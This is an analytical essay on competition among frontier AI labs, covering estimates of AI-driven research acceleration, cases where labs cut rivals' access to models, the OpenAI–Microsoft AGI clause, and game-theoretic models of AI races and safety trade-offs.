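About 70% of researchers at OpenAI use four or more AI agents in their work, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI models that write code for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. It didn't give the starting share, which may have been tiny.

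Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, bring together what the labs and others have measured:

- Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, in a survey the company published in April 2026. In METR's survey of technical workers, the reported gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.
- When people have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, models generally do better than they do. The same models fail most complex debugging problems.
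- Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its own researchers. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, against 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

People are not very good at judging how much AI helps them. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and they cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which AI slowed experienced programmers. But the different kinds of evidence agree on the direction, and the models are clearly more useful for research than they were a year earlier.

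Leads between released models haven't obviously grown as a result. The last two in the table are the shortest, and Epoch still describes the rise in the top score since September 2024 as a straight line. As of the autumn, Anthropic hadn't found that any current model had crossed its threshold for sharply accelerated progress. I think this is weak evidence, because most of the growth in Claude's share came after February, and OpenAI was automating its research at the same time.

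### Whether the feedback could sustain itself

Once AI does most of the research, progress might keep speeding up even if a lab added no more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and ask when it would happen. Automating all the research wouldn't guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the models' ability to find them.

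In their simplest estimate, the feedback sustains itself if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* measures how much more efficient a lab's algorithms become as research effort grows, *e* measures how much research effort grows as models become more capable, and *c* measures how much more capable models become as algorithms improve. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it needs half the computing power to train an equally capable model.

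They estimate *c* at about 6.5 on Epoch's index, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set *r* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The product therefore exceeds 1 if *e* is above about 0.15, that is, if each extra point on the index makes a lab's research at least 15% more productive.

Suppose a lab doubles the efficiency of its algorithms and its next model scores 4.5 points higher. If each point adds a little over 15% to research effort, effort doubles. That eventually doubles efficiency again, and the next round is as large as the last. If each point adds only 9%, effort rises by a little less than half, so each round is smaller than the one before and the acceleration fades.

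They think Anthropic was at roughly 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain and possibly zero. If AI had since made engineers four times as productive, the average gain would be about 9% a point. A twofold gain, the top of METR's range, would average only about 4% a point.

This estimate could easily be wrong. The average may hide a recent increase. If productivity went from two to four times its original level over just the last 4 of the 16 points, the recent gain was about 19% a point, already above the threshold. The value of *r* is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a figure from a 2024 study of only the first stage of training. A 2026 estimate for the whole process is ten times a year. If research effort grew at the assumed rate, that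 would make *r* about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% calculated for Anthropic. But research effort may be growing faster than assumed, since labs now spend so much more on AI coding, and that would push the threshold back up.

Even a strong feedback loop can stall in several ways. A lab might run short of chips for experiments, which took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, or its models might lack the judgement to choose good research questions. AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that each cost $50 million, and AI makes the second ten times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making the second stage ten times cheaper again saves only another $4.5 million, and the first stage still costs $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary gain a growth spurt. They think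 AI will very likely help with some parts of model training more than others, which makes growth spurts likely.

Forecasts of automation and acceleration can therefore differ without contradicting each other. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028 at 60%. In a METR study published in August 2025, experts put the chance that growth in effective computing power (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple by 2029 at 20%, and forecasters with strong track records put it at 8%. The METR forecasts predate most of the evidence on automation, and the same people might give higher numbers now.

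### When faster research lengthens a lead

Self-sustaining acceleration in the leading lab wouldn't necessarily lengthen its lead in time. If the runner-up goes through the same acceleration a little later, only the gap in ability grows, as with the two cars on the motorway ramp. What matters is how long each lab takes to cover the same ground:

new lead = old lead + follower's time − leader's time

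Suppose lab A is two months ahead of lab B, and both now need a year to gain 14 points. Automation then lets lab A gain the next 14 in three months. What happens to its lead depends on lab B:

| Lab B's position | Time lab B needs | New lead |
|---|---|---|
| It automates its research equally well | 3 months | 2 months |
| It has fewer chips and can't use lab A's model | 5 months | 4 months |
| It can buy lab A's model or copy its methods | 2 months | 1 month |

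In the first case, lab A's lead is still two months, but it now equals about 9 points instead of about 2. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this could turn small differences in technical skill between companies into large differences in capability and power. If progress became ten times as fast, even a seven-week lead would equal about 19 points, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

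A careful lab that plans to pause needs a lead in calendar time, which wouldn't grow if both labs sped up equally. People who worry about a decisive strategic advantage care more about the gap in ability, which could become dangerous even if the lead in months stayed the same. That gap could also close again. If both labs went through a period of rapid progress, lab A would reach the limit first and slow down, and lab B would narrow the gap until it reached the same limit two months later.

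Only the second case would lengthen a lab's lead, measured in time. Chips are a likely cause, because the leader can buy more of them with its extra income, and the follower could have too few to accelerate in the same way. New methods may also help large training runs more than small ones. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. A follower with a small data centre would then gain less from the same ideas, even if it stole all of them. The leader would face a similar limit, because its models might invent methods that didn't help until it had built bigger data centres.

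A lab might also pull ahead in some abilities but not others. Models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. If feedback works mainly through such tasks, the leader could get far ahead in designing algorithms while its rivals kept up in medicine or negotiation. Under the definition of AGI used here, such a leader might not have AGI. Its lead could still spread to other abilities if its models discovered a way to learn new skills from very few examples.

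### The measurement that would decide it

Labs could publish much of the missing data without giving away their methods. Cunningham and colleagues want figures for how fast a lab's algorithms improve, how it divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of its technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on what labs spend on running models for research. They also propose a trial to measure how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity, for instance by giving some teams the newest model and others the previous one.

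Some of the people who could supply these figures also want more openness. InfoCom reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Clark signed a paper with researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, urgently calling for more transparency about how far labs have automated model development. They signed in a personal capacity, and OpenAI declined to comment on the paper.

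These figures would show whether a lab was speeding up, but not whether its rivals were keeping pace. To find that out, an outside body would have to give every leading lab's internal models the same secret tests as soon as they were trained, and record when each lab first passed a series of fixed levels. If the runner-up passed every level two months after the leader, automation would be widening the gap in ability but not the lead in time. If the delay grew from two months to three and then five at successive levels, while AI did more and more of the research, the lead in time would be growing too.

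## What labs have already done to keep rivals back

Nobody has shown that any lab has AGI, so the closest evidence of what a lab would do with it is how labs treat their rivals now. Labs have cut off each other's access to models, banned customers from building competing ones, and kept some of their strongest models from most users. A lab may do these things to hold back a competitor, but it may also be short of computing power, worried about criminals, or unwilling to supply a company that has broken a promise. One decision can serve several of these purposes, and a company has an incentive to emphasise the most respectable one.

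### A customer that might join a rival

In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude models it supplied to Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool. Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was planning to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), other providers could supply some capacity, but not enough. Windsurf's free and trial users could then use the models only with their own API key, an access code linked to an account, which meant paying for the use themselves.

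Anthropic first attributed the decision to limited capacity. Its spokesperson, Steve Mnich, said it was giving priority to "sustainable partnerships", The American Bazaar reported. Within days Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the main reason was the reported takeover. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, though he also mentioned limited computing power.

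A shortage of chips can explain why Anthropic dropped a customer, but not why it chose Windsurf, which said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. Windsurf also competed with Claude Code, the coding tool Anthropic had launched that February. Chips serving Windsurf weren't available for Anthropic's own product or research, so the shortage gave Anthropic one more reason to drop a competitor.

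This is fairly ordinary business, since a parts supplier might well stop dealing with a customer that its main competitor was about to buy. But Anthropic acted while Windsurf was still independent, as far as outsiders knew, which is why van Klinken (2025) called the move striking in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic*. Windsurf never joined OpenAI. Its executives and key staff went to Google, and the company merged with Cognition, another software firm.

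The cut hurt Windsurf, but the company could still offer its users Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at three-quarters of the usual price. Gemini was a workable substitute because the leading models were close in quality. If one lab had AGI and nobody else had anything similar, a company it cut off would have no such alternative.

### A rival that was already a customer

Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had found OpenAI's engineers using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without its approval. OpenAI replied that it had been comparing models to measure progress and improve safety, which it called standard industry practice.

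According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which draws on a report in Wired, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models. The tests covered coding, creative writing, and how the models handled subjects such as self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

Testing a rival's model is hard to separate from learning how to beat it, because the same test can serve both purposes. Suppose OpenAI gave its own model and Claude the same 1,000 programming tasks and found that its model failed 80 that Claude could do. OpenAI could simply record the comparison, or it could train its model on that kind of task until the gap closed.

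Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse took this as a promise to OpenAI, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic hadn't made clear whether OpenAI would qualify. The exception is some evidence against a purely competitive motive, because it lets outsiders look for dangerous behaviour in Claude. OpenAI called the restriction disappointing and pointed out that it hadn't restricted Anthropic's access to OpenAI's models.

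Taken literally, the ban on competing products covers far more than rival labs. A firm that builds legal software on Claude becomes a competitor once Anthropic launches a legal assistant. Anthropic can approve exceptions, and it has reason to keep its customers, whose fees pay for its chips. But an AGI could do the work of almost any company, so a lab that owned one could compete with nearly all its customers. A clause like this would let the lab choose which of them to keep supplying.

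Many software licences forbid customers to take a product apart and copy it, so the clause alone is weak evidence that Anthropic wants to stop others catching up. How a lab enforces such a clause, and against whom, is better evidence of its intentions.

### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026 about Cursor, a popular coding tool. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX, which by then included xAI, had just completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker, announced in June. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and was already training a model jointly with Cursor.

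On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final date. It would also withhold future models, including Astra, which was about to launch. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives distrust of Elon Musk's businesses as the reason. The company says that Twitter, after Musk bought it, broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also says it has a new level of responsibility for how customers use Astra.

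If OpenAI's account is accurate, it had good reason to be cautious. Its contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after Cursor's ownership changed, so it couldn't wait long to see how SpaceX behaved. OpenAI also gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks, far more than Windsurf got.

But OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding tool that competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthens Codex and turns access to models into a competitive weapon. Cursor's takeover by another developer of leading AI models prompted the decision. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, and could have dropped it much earlier if it had wanted only to weaken a competing coding tool. Nor was it worried only about what SpaceX might do with Astra, since it could have withheld that model and kept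 supplying its older ones.

Developers can still use OpenAI's supported models in Cursor with their own API keys, according to IDC. That fits OpenAI's stated reason fairly well, since each developer then deals directly with OpenAI, but it also lets OpenAI keep earning revenue from them.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave different reasons for dropping Windsurf and Cursor, but each acted after news that a competing lab was buying the customer. Both customers made coding tools. Coding is an important market for the labs, and AI must be able to code to speed up AI research. A lab that only wanted to protect its sales would therefore have guarded the same product as a lab that wanted to win the race to AGI.

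### Distillation and hidden reasoning

A contract does little to stop a company that hides its identity. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their models on the outputs (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic said this violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, though Fortune (2026) described the accusation as one of breaking corporate law. The figures are Anthropic's own, and none of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

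Distillation is hard to stop partly because the accounts involved can look ordinary. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which a busy programmer might reach legitimately. Distillation can also be cheap. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words by which labs charge) and a million tokens cost $15, all 16 million answers would cost $240,000, a tiny fraction of what a leading lab spends on developing a model.

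Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says that labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but it objects to competitors secretly distilling Claude. It has an obvious commercial reason to object. It could also have a safety reason, because a copy may have the original's abilities without its training to refuse dangerous requests. And a lab that blocks companies in some countries for national security reasons would want to stop them from using distillation to get around the block.

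Any of these reasons would lead Anthropic to close the accounts, so we can't infer much from the closures about which one mattered most. The problem also extends beyond Chinese companies, since Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms and OpenAI accused xAI.

Labs also make distillation harder by hiding some of what their models write. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. A rival can teach its own model very little with just the final answer to a hard maths problem, but the reasoning could teach it how to approach other problems. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason.

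OpenAI also had a safety reason for keeping the model's reasoning secret. It wanted to read the reasoning for signs that the model was trying to manipulate users, and this works less well if a lab has trained the model to make its reasoning presentable to customers. But that doesn't require secrecy from everyone, because a lab could let outside safety researchers read the full text under a confidentiality agreement and give up very little of its competitive advantage.

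### Models that most customers can't have

A lab that refuses to sell to one rival gives up a little revenue. It may give up much more by withholding a model from nearly everyone, which labs have also begun to do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model to reach the highest risk level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Only a small group of testers can use Astra's full cyber abilities, and the version sold to the public refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI has shelved the public release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

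The case for such limits as protection against misuse is strongest in cybersecurity. Suppose a model can find a hundred serious flaws in a program that millions of people use. If the program's makers get the model a month before everyone else, they can repair most of the flaws before criminals know about them. If everyone gets it on the same day, an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the makers haven't yet repaired.

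A lab gains from such a restriction even if its only aim is to prevent misuse. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, while the lab's own staff can keep using it. By April, Anthropic was testing Mythos Preview on research decisions. The limited release didn't keep Anthropic's best work off the market for long, though. About two months later, the company released Claude Fable 5, which matched the highest score that any OpenAI model then had on Epoch's index. Anthropic may still have been holding some abilities back, since a model on general sale needn't have every ability of a restricted one.

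OpenAI restricts one dangerous kind of ability in Astra and sells the rest. This fits a fear of misuse better than refusing to release Astra at all would have. A competitor building its next model would mostly need help with ordinary programming and data analysis, which Astra still offers.

OpenAI also has an unreleased mathematics model, though it has published some of the model's results. Fear of misuse is a less plausible explanation here, because a new theorem is of little use to a criminal. The model might be dangerous in other ways, cost too much to run for customers, or be unfinished. Of all these cases, this one is closest to hoarding, since OpenAI's staff have a powerful research tool that nobody else can use. Mathematicians can still learn from the published proofs, but rival labs learn very little from them about how to build the model.

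### The right to keep AGI from Microsoft

OpenAI once had a contractual right to withhold AGI from Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft went on to invest more than $13 billion, and the clause could have denied it rights to OpenAI's most valuable technology.

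The contract needed a definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves a lot of room for argument. According to a report by The Information, cited by Willison, the two companies agreed on a financial definition in 2023. OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That definition is based on profit rather than ability, so a system that surpassed every scientist would not count as AGI unless it could earn that much.

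Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI alone decide when it had reached AGI. Some observers thought OpenAI could use this power to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The companies rewrote the agreement in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and again in April 2026.

| Agreement | Who decides that OpenAI has AGI | What Microsoft loses at that point |
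|---|---|---|
| Original | OpenAI alone | Its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an independent panel of experts agrees | Exclusivity, its share of revenue and its rights to OpenAI's research, but not its right to use models and products through 2032 |
| April 2026 | The announcement names nobody | Neither its licence through 2032 nor its share of revenue through 2030, as far as the announcement goes |

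Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research are the most relevant to hoarding. The 2025 agreement defined "research" as the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models, including models meant only for internal use. Microsoft would keep its rights to this research until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Suppose OpenAI had built AGI in 2028 under those terms and the panel had agreed that it was AGI. Microsoft could have used the model through 2032 if OpenAI had sold it, but would have had no right to it if OpenAI had kept it for its own researchers. The agreement therefore gave OpenAI an extra reason to keep its best model inside the company.

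The same agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so, the resulting models were subject to thresholds on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI was treating its closest partner as a possible competitor, even though the thresholds were well above what the leading models of the time needed.

The AGI clause may not have gone completely. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it hadn't changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude from this phrase that the AGI condition no longer applies. They are surely right about the payments. But the announcement gives Microsoft a licence to OpenAI's models and products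 and doesn't mention its rights to research. The public still doesn't know whether Microsoft has any claim to a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

The original clause could have served either motive. OpenAI's founders feared that one technology giant would control AGI, so they had a sincere reason to keep it from Microsoft. The clause also gave OpenAI a bargaining chip, much of which the company eventually traded away. By then, both companies' leaders had played down AGI. As The Decoder reports, Sam Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had earlier dismissed claims of reaching it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". A company that expected to build AGI soon and keep it permanently would have had a strong reason to hold on to the clause, but OpenAI accepted weaker terms in return for commercial freedom it could use immediately.

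### Labs that supply their rivals

Since April 2026 OpenAI has been able to sell all its products through any cloud provider, which is evidence against the idea that labs simply want to isolate their competitors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) predicted that this would lead to deals with Microsoft's rivals, such as Amazon. Directions on Microsoft reports that OpenAI had already planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips, and that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon also owns part of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells a coding assistant that competes with OpenAI's Codex.

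The leading labs need so many chips and so much money that they have to deal with companies that also back or own their competitors. A lab could avoid these deals only if someone else paid for its computing power, and a hoarding lab would face the same obstacle.

If a bank uses an OpenAI model through a rival's cloud, such as Amazon's, OpenAI earns revenue and Amazon earns a fee, but Amazon's own AI team learns little from it. Labs have been much less willing to sell when another lab could use the model to improve its own models.

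Labs also publish safety research and cut their prices. Publishing safety research is better evidence of goodwill than cutting prices, because a lab that cared only about winning would keep to itself anything its rivals could use. But publishing also helps a lab recruit researchers, and the lab can choose to publish only work it loses little by sharing. A price cut gives more people access to AI, but it also takes customers from competitors, who then have less to spend on chips. Support for regulation is also ambiguous evidence of goodwill, since critics accuse labs of seeking rules that would shut out their rivals.

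### How to tell caution from competition

A lab that fears misuse and a lab that fears its competitors will both restrict their models, but they should go about it differently.

| Decision | If the lab fears misuse | If the lab fears competitors |
|---|---|---|
| What to withhold | Dangerous abilities | Abilities that help to build better AI |
| Whom to refuse | Anyone it can't trust, rival or not | Other labs and the companies they own |
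| When to start | When tests reveal a danger | When a rival gets close or buys a customer |
| When to stop | When its safeguards work | When it has a better model for its own use |
| What to tell rivals | The dangers it found and how to reduce them | As little as possible |

On this basis, Anthropic's decision about Windsurf looks competitive, and OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber abilities look cautious. The Cursor decision has features of both. It came after a rival bought the customer, but OpenAI could also point to a history of broken agreements.

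The date on which a lab lifts a restriction may not show why the lab imposed it. Suppose a lab withholds a model, saying that criminals might misuse it, and releases it a week after a rival releases something equally capable. A lab that cared only about safety might do this, because withholding the model prevents much less harm once criminals can get the same abilities elsewhere, but so might a lab that was only protecting its lead. The lab's motives would be easier to judge if it had announced its conditions in advance. If it had promised in January to release the model once an outside tester found that it refused 99% of harmful requests, anyone could check in June whether it had kept that promise.

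How a lab uses a restricted model internally may be more revealing than whom it sells the model to. If the lab trusts the model and worries only that criminals would misuse it, it can reasonably let its own staff use it every day. But if it suspects that the model has the wrong aims, it takes a serious risk by putting thousands of copies to work on the next model. A lab that withheld such a model from customers on safety grounds but kept using it for research would extend its lead while taking much of the risk it claimed to be avoiding.

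A lab that was using its lead for safety would shift computing power away from the restricted model's work on building its successor and towards studying the restricted model itself. Outsiders can't check for this shift without public figures on how much computing power goes to each.

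## What models and experiments say about competition and caution

A lab can restrict its models for several reasons at once, so its conduct alone doesn't show whether competition makes it less careful. Economists and game theorists instead make assumptions about what each lab wants and work out how fast it would choose to develop AI. This approach can't prove that real labs behave the same way, but it helps identify which assumptions lead to a race and which lead to restraint.

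### Why a big lead leaves room for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later papers on AI races still cite, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

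How much risk the teams take depends on how hostile they are to each other, again on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't mind who builds a safe AI. At 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's skill and have a hostility of 0.5. The leader's skill is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a safe AI of its own. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of a safe AI that it values half as much, which is worth the same. The follower gains nothing by lowering its safety, so the leader can keep its safety level at 0.6 without being overtaken, and the risk of disaster is 40%.

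In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead in skill divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead in skill | Risk of disaster, hostility 0.5 | Risk of disaster, hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

This supports part of the case for a careful lab. A lab that is well ahead can take precautions without tempting its rivals to gamble, and it can take more precautions if its rivals don't fear its victory.

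Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. If skill and risk-taking matter about equally, the teams are as hostile to each other as possible, and no team knows its own or its rivals' skill, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

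Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. In their model, with two fully hostile teams and skill counting for twice as much as risk-taking, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either's skill. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own skill, and to 42% if both teams know both. A team that learns its rival is close in skill cuts its safety precautions to stay ahead.

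This seems to count against publishing more about what labs are doing. But the teams in this model choose their safety level only once, so they can't reward each other for holding back. Real labs can respond to each other for months or years.

### What a lab wants in return for a month's delay

Armstrong and colleagues measured leads in skill, but a lab deciding whether to slow down needs to know its lead in months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs going through the takeoff period together. Each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses a fixed share for making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

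Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows more about controlling its models when it reaches each new level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level, which adds to the danger. With Gan's main set of numbers, the extra knowledge matters more than the extra time, so delay makes the takeoff safer.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs would destroy the business of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as a single lab's business. Arriving earlier makes a lab more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

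Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the risks in each moment of the takeoff. It can exceed 100%, since a cumulative hazard of *H* means that the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 139%, for example, gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if it would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

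Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values money that arrives a month later. The strength of the contest, *κ*, measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of what the whole industry would be worth. Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half.

A lab that waits a month on its own loses 0.25% of its expected value because the money comes later. It loses another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize, which makes 2.75% in all. But the other two labs carry on as before, so it removes only a third of the hazard that would disappear if all three waited. A month therefore has to be worth three times 2.75%, or 8.25%, before the lab will accept it. That total has three parts:

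| Part of the hurdle | Calculation | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | *r* | 0.25 |
| Hazard borne by the other labs | (*N* − 1) × *r* = 2 × 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The contest for the prize | *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π* = 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | | 8.25 |

Under a common rule, all three labs wait together. None loses ground to the others, and they get the full reduction in hazard, so a month's delay needs a safety benefit of only 0.25% to be worthwhile. Labs racing each other require a benefit about 33 times as large.

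### From 18 months to 69

Gan then calculates how fast the labs would go. He can also remove either the contest or the hazard that labs impose on each other to see how much each contributes.

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
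| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone closes about 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the labs already count all the hazard they add closes only 39%. It would therefore be misleading to attribute nine-tenths of the race to commercial competition. The effects of the contest and of ignoring hazard multiply, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its odds.

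Even a research share of 0.06% would eventually amount to a lot of computing power, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. It would grow almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so 0.06% of it would then exceed a lab's entire computing power at the start. A rule that could delay AGI by no more than a year would reduce the risk much less, leaving a 47% chance of catastrophe.

The risk also rises with the number of labs. With two labs, the takeoff lasts about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. Four labs put everything they can into research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes here that two labs are as dangerous in total as four if they all go at the same speed. If each extra lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he tried.

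Making labs do more safety research isn't a substitute for limiting their speed. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% makes the labs race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. The White House Accord of September 2026 covers safety controls but not speed, so on this model it wouldn't slow the race.

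### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, if every lab published each capability finding immediately, labs would slow to the pace that a common rule would set, even without such a rule. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer help any of them win the prize.

Publishing would also change how a lab weighs the danger. All three labs would work from the same discoveries, and each would supply a third of the industry's research. If one lab worked harder, it would bring everyone's AGI forward by a third as much as if all three did, and add a third as much hazard. Each lab would therefore face the same trade-off between speed and safety as the whole industry.

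This is the best formal support so far for the total research transparency that Kokotajlo and his co-authors want. But the result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that published three months late would have a three-month head start, which would bring back some of the contest. A lab could also withhold its best ideas. Gan leaves out foreign labs, which could read everything and publish nothing. The American labs would then still be competing, and their publications would help their foreign rivals.

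### One lab slows down alone

Publishing everything requires all the labs to take part. Gan also asks what happens if one lab commits to a lower research share while the other two do what suits them best.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | If the same limit bound every lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
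| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, one lab's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what a common rule would. Most of that comes from the lab's own cut rather than its influence on rivals. If a lab cut its research to 0.06% and its rivals ignored it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61%, because Gan assumes that each lab contributes a third of the hazard. The rivals' reaction lowers it by only another four percentage points.

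Rivals could even respond to one lab's restraint by slowing down. With that lab almost out of the race, each of the other two already has nearly an even chance of the prize, so it gains slightly less by speeding up. But if the prize were worth less than three times a lab's ordinary business, rivals would respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about commitments in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convince the others that it will spend more on safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work. This makes the race safer and can leave every firm better off. To convince its rivals, a lab would have to show them how it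 divides its computing power, which no lab now does.

### What the numbers rest on

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Both figures are the forecasters' judgements, not measurements. He also assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. His model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to cause a race, but it isn't evidence that the contest is that strong.

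A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lead of three and a half months, the median in the earlier comparison of OpenAI's models with their nearest rivals, would raise a lab's chance of the prize from 33% to about 39%. That small advantage is enough to drive Gan's race, because each lab gains so little safety by waiting.

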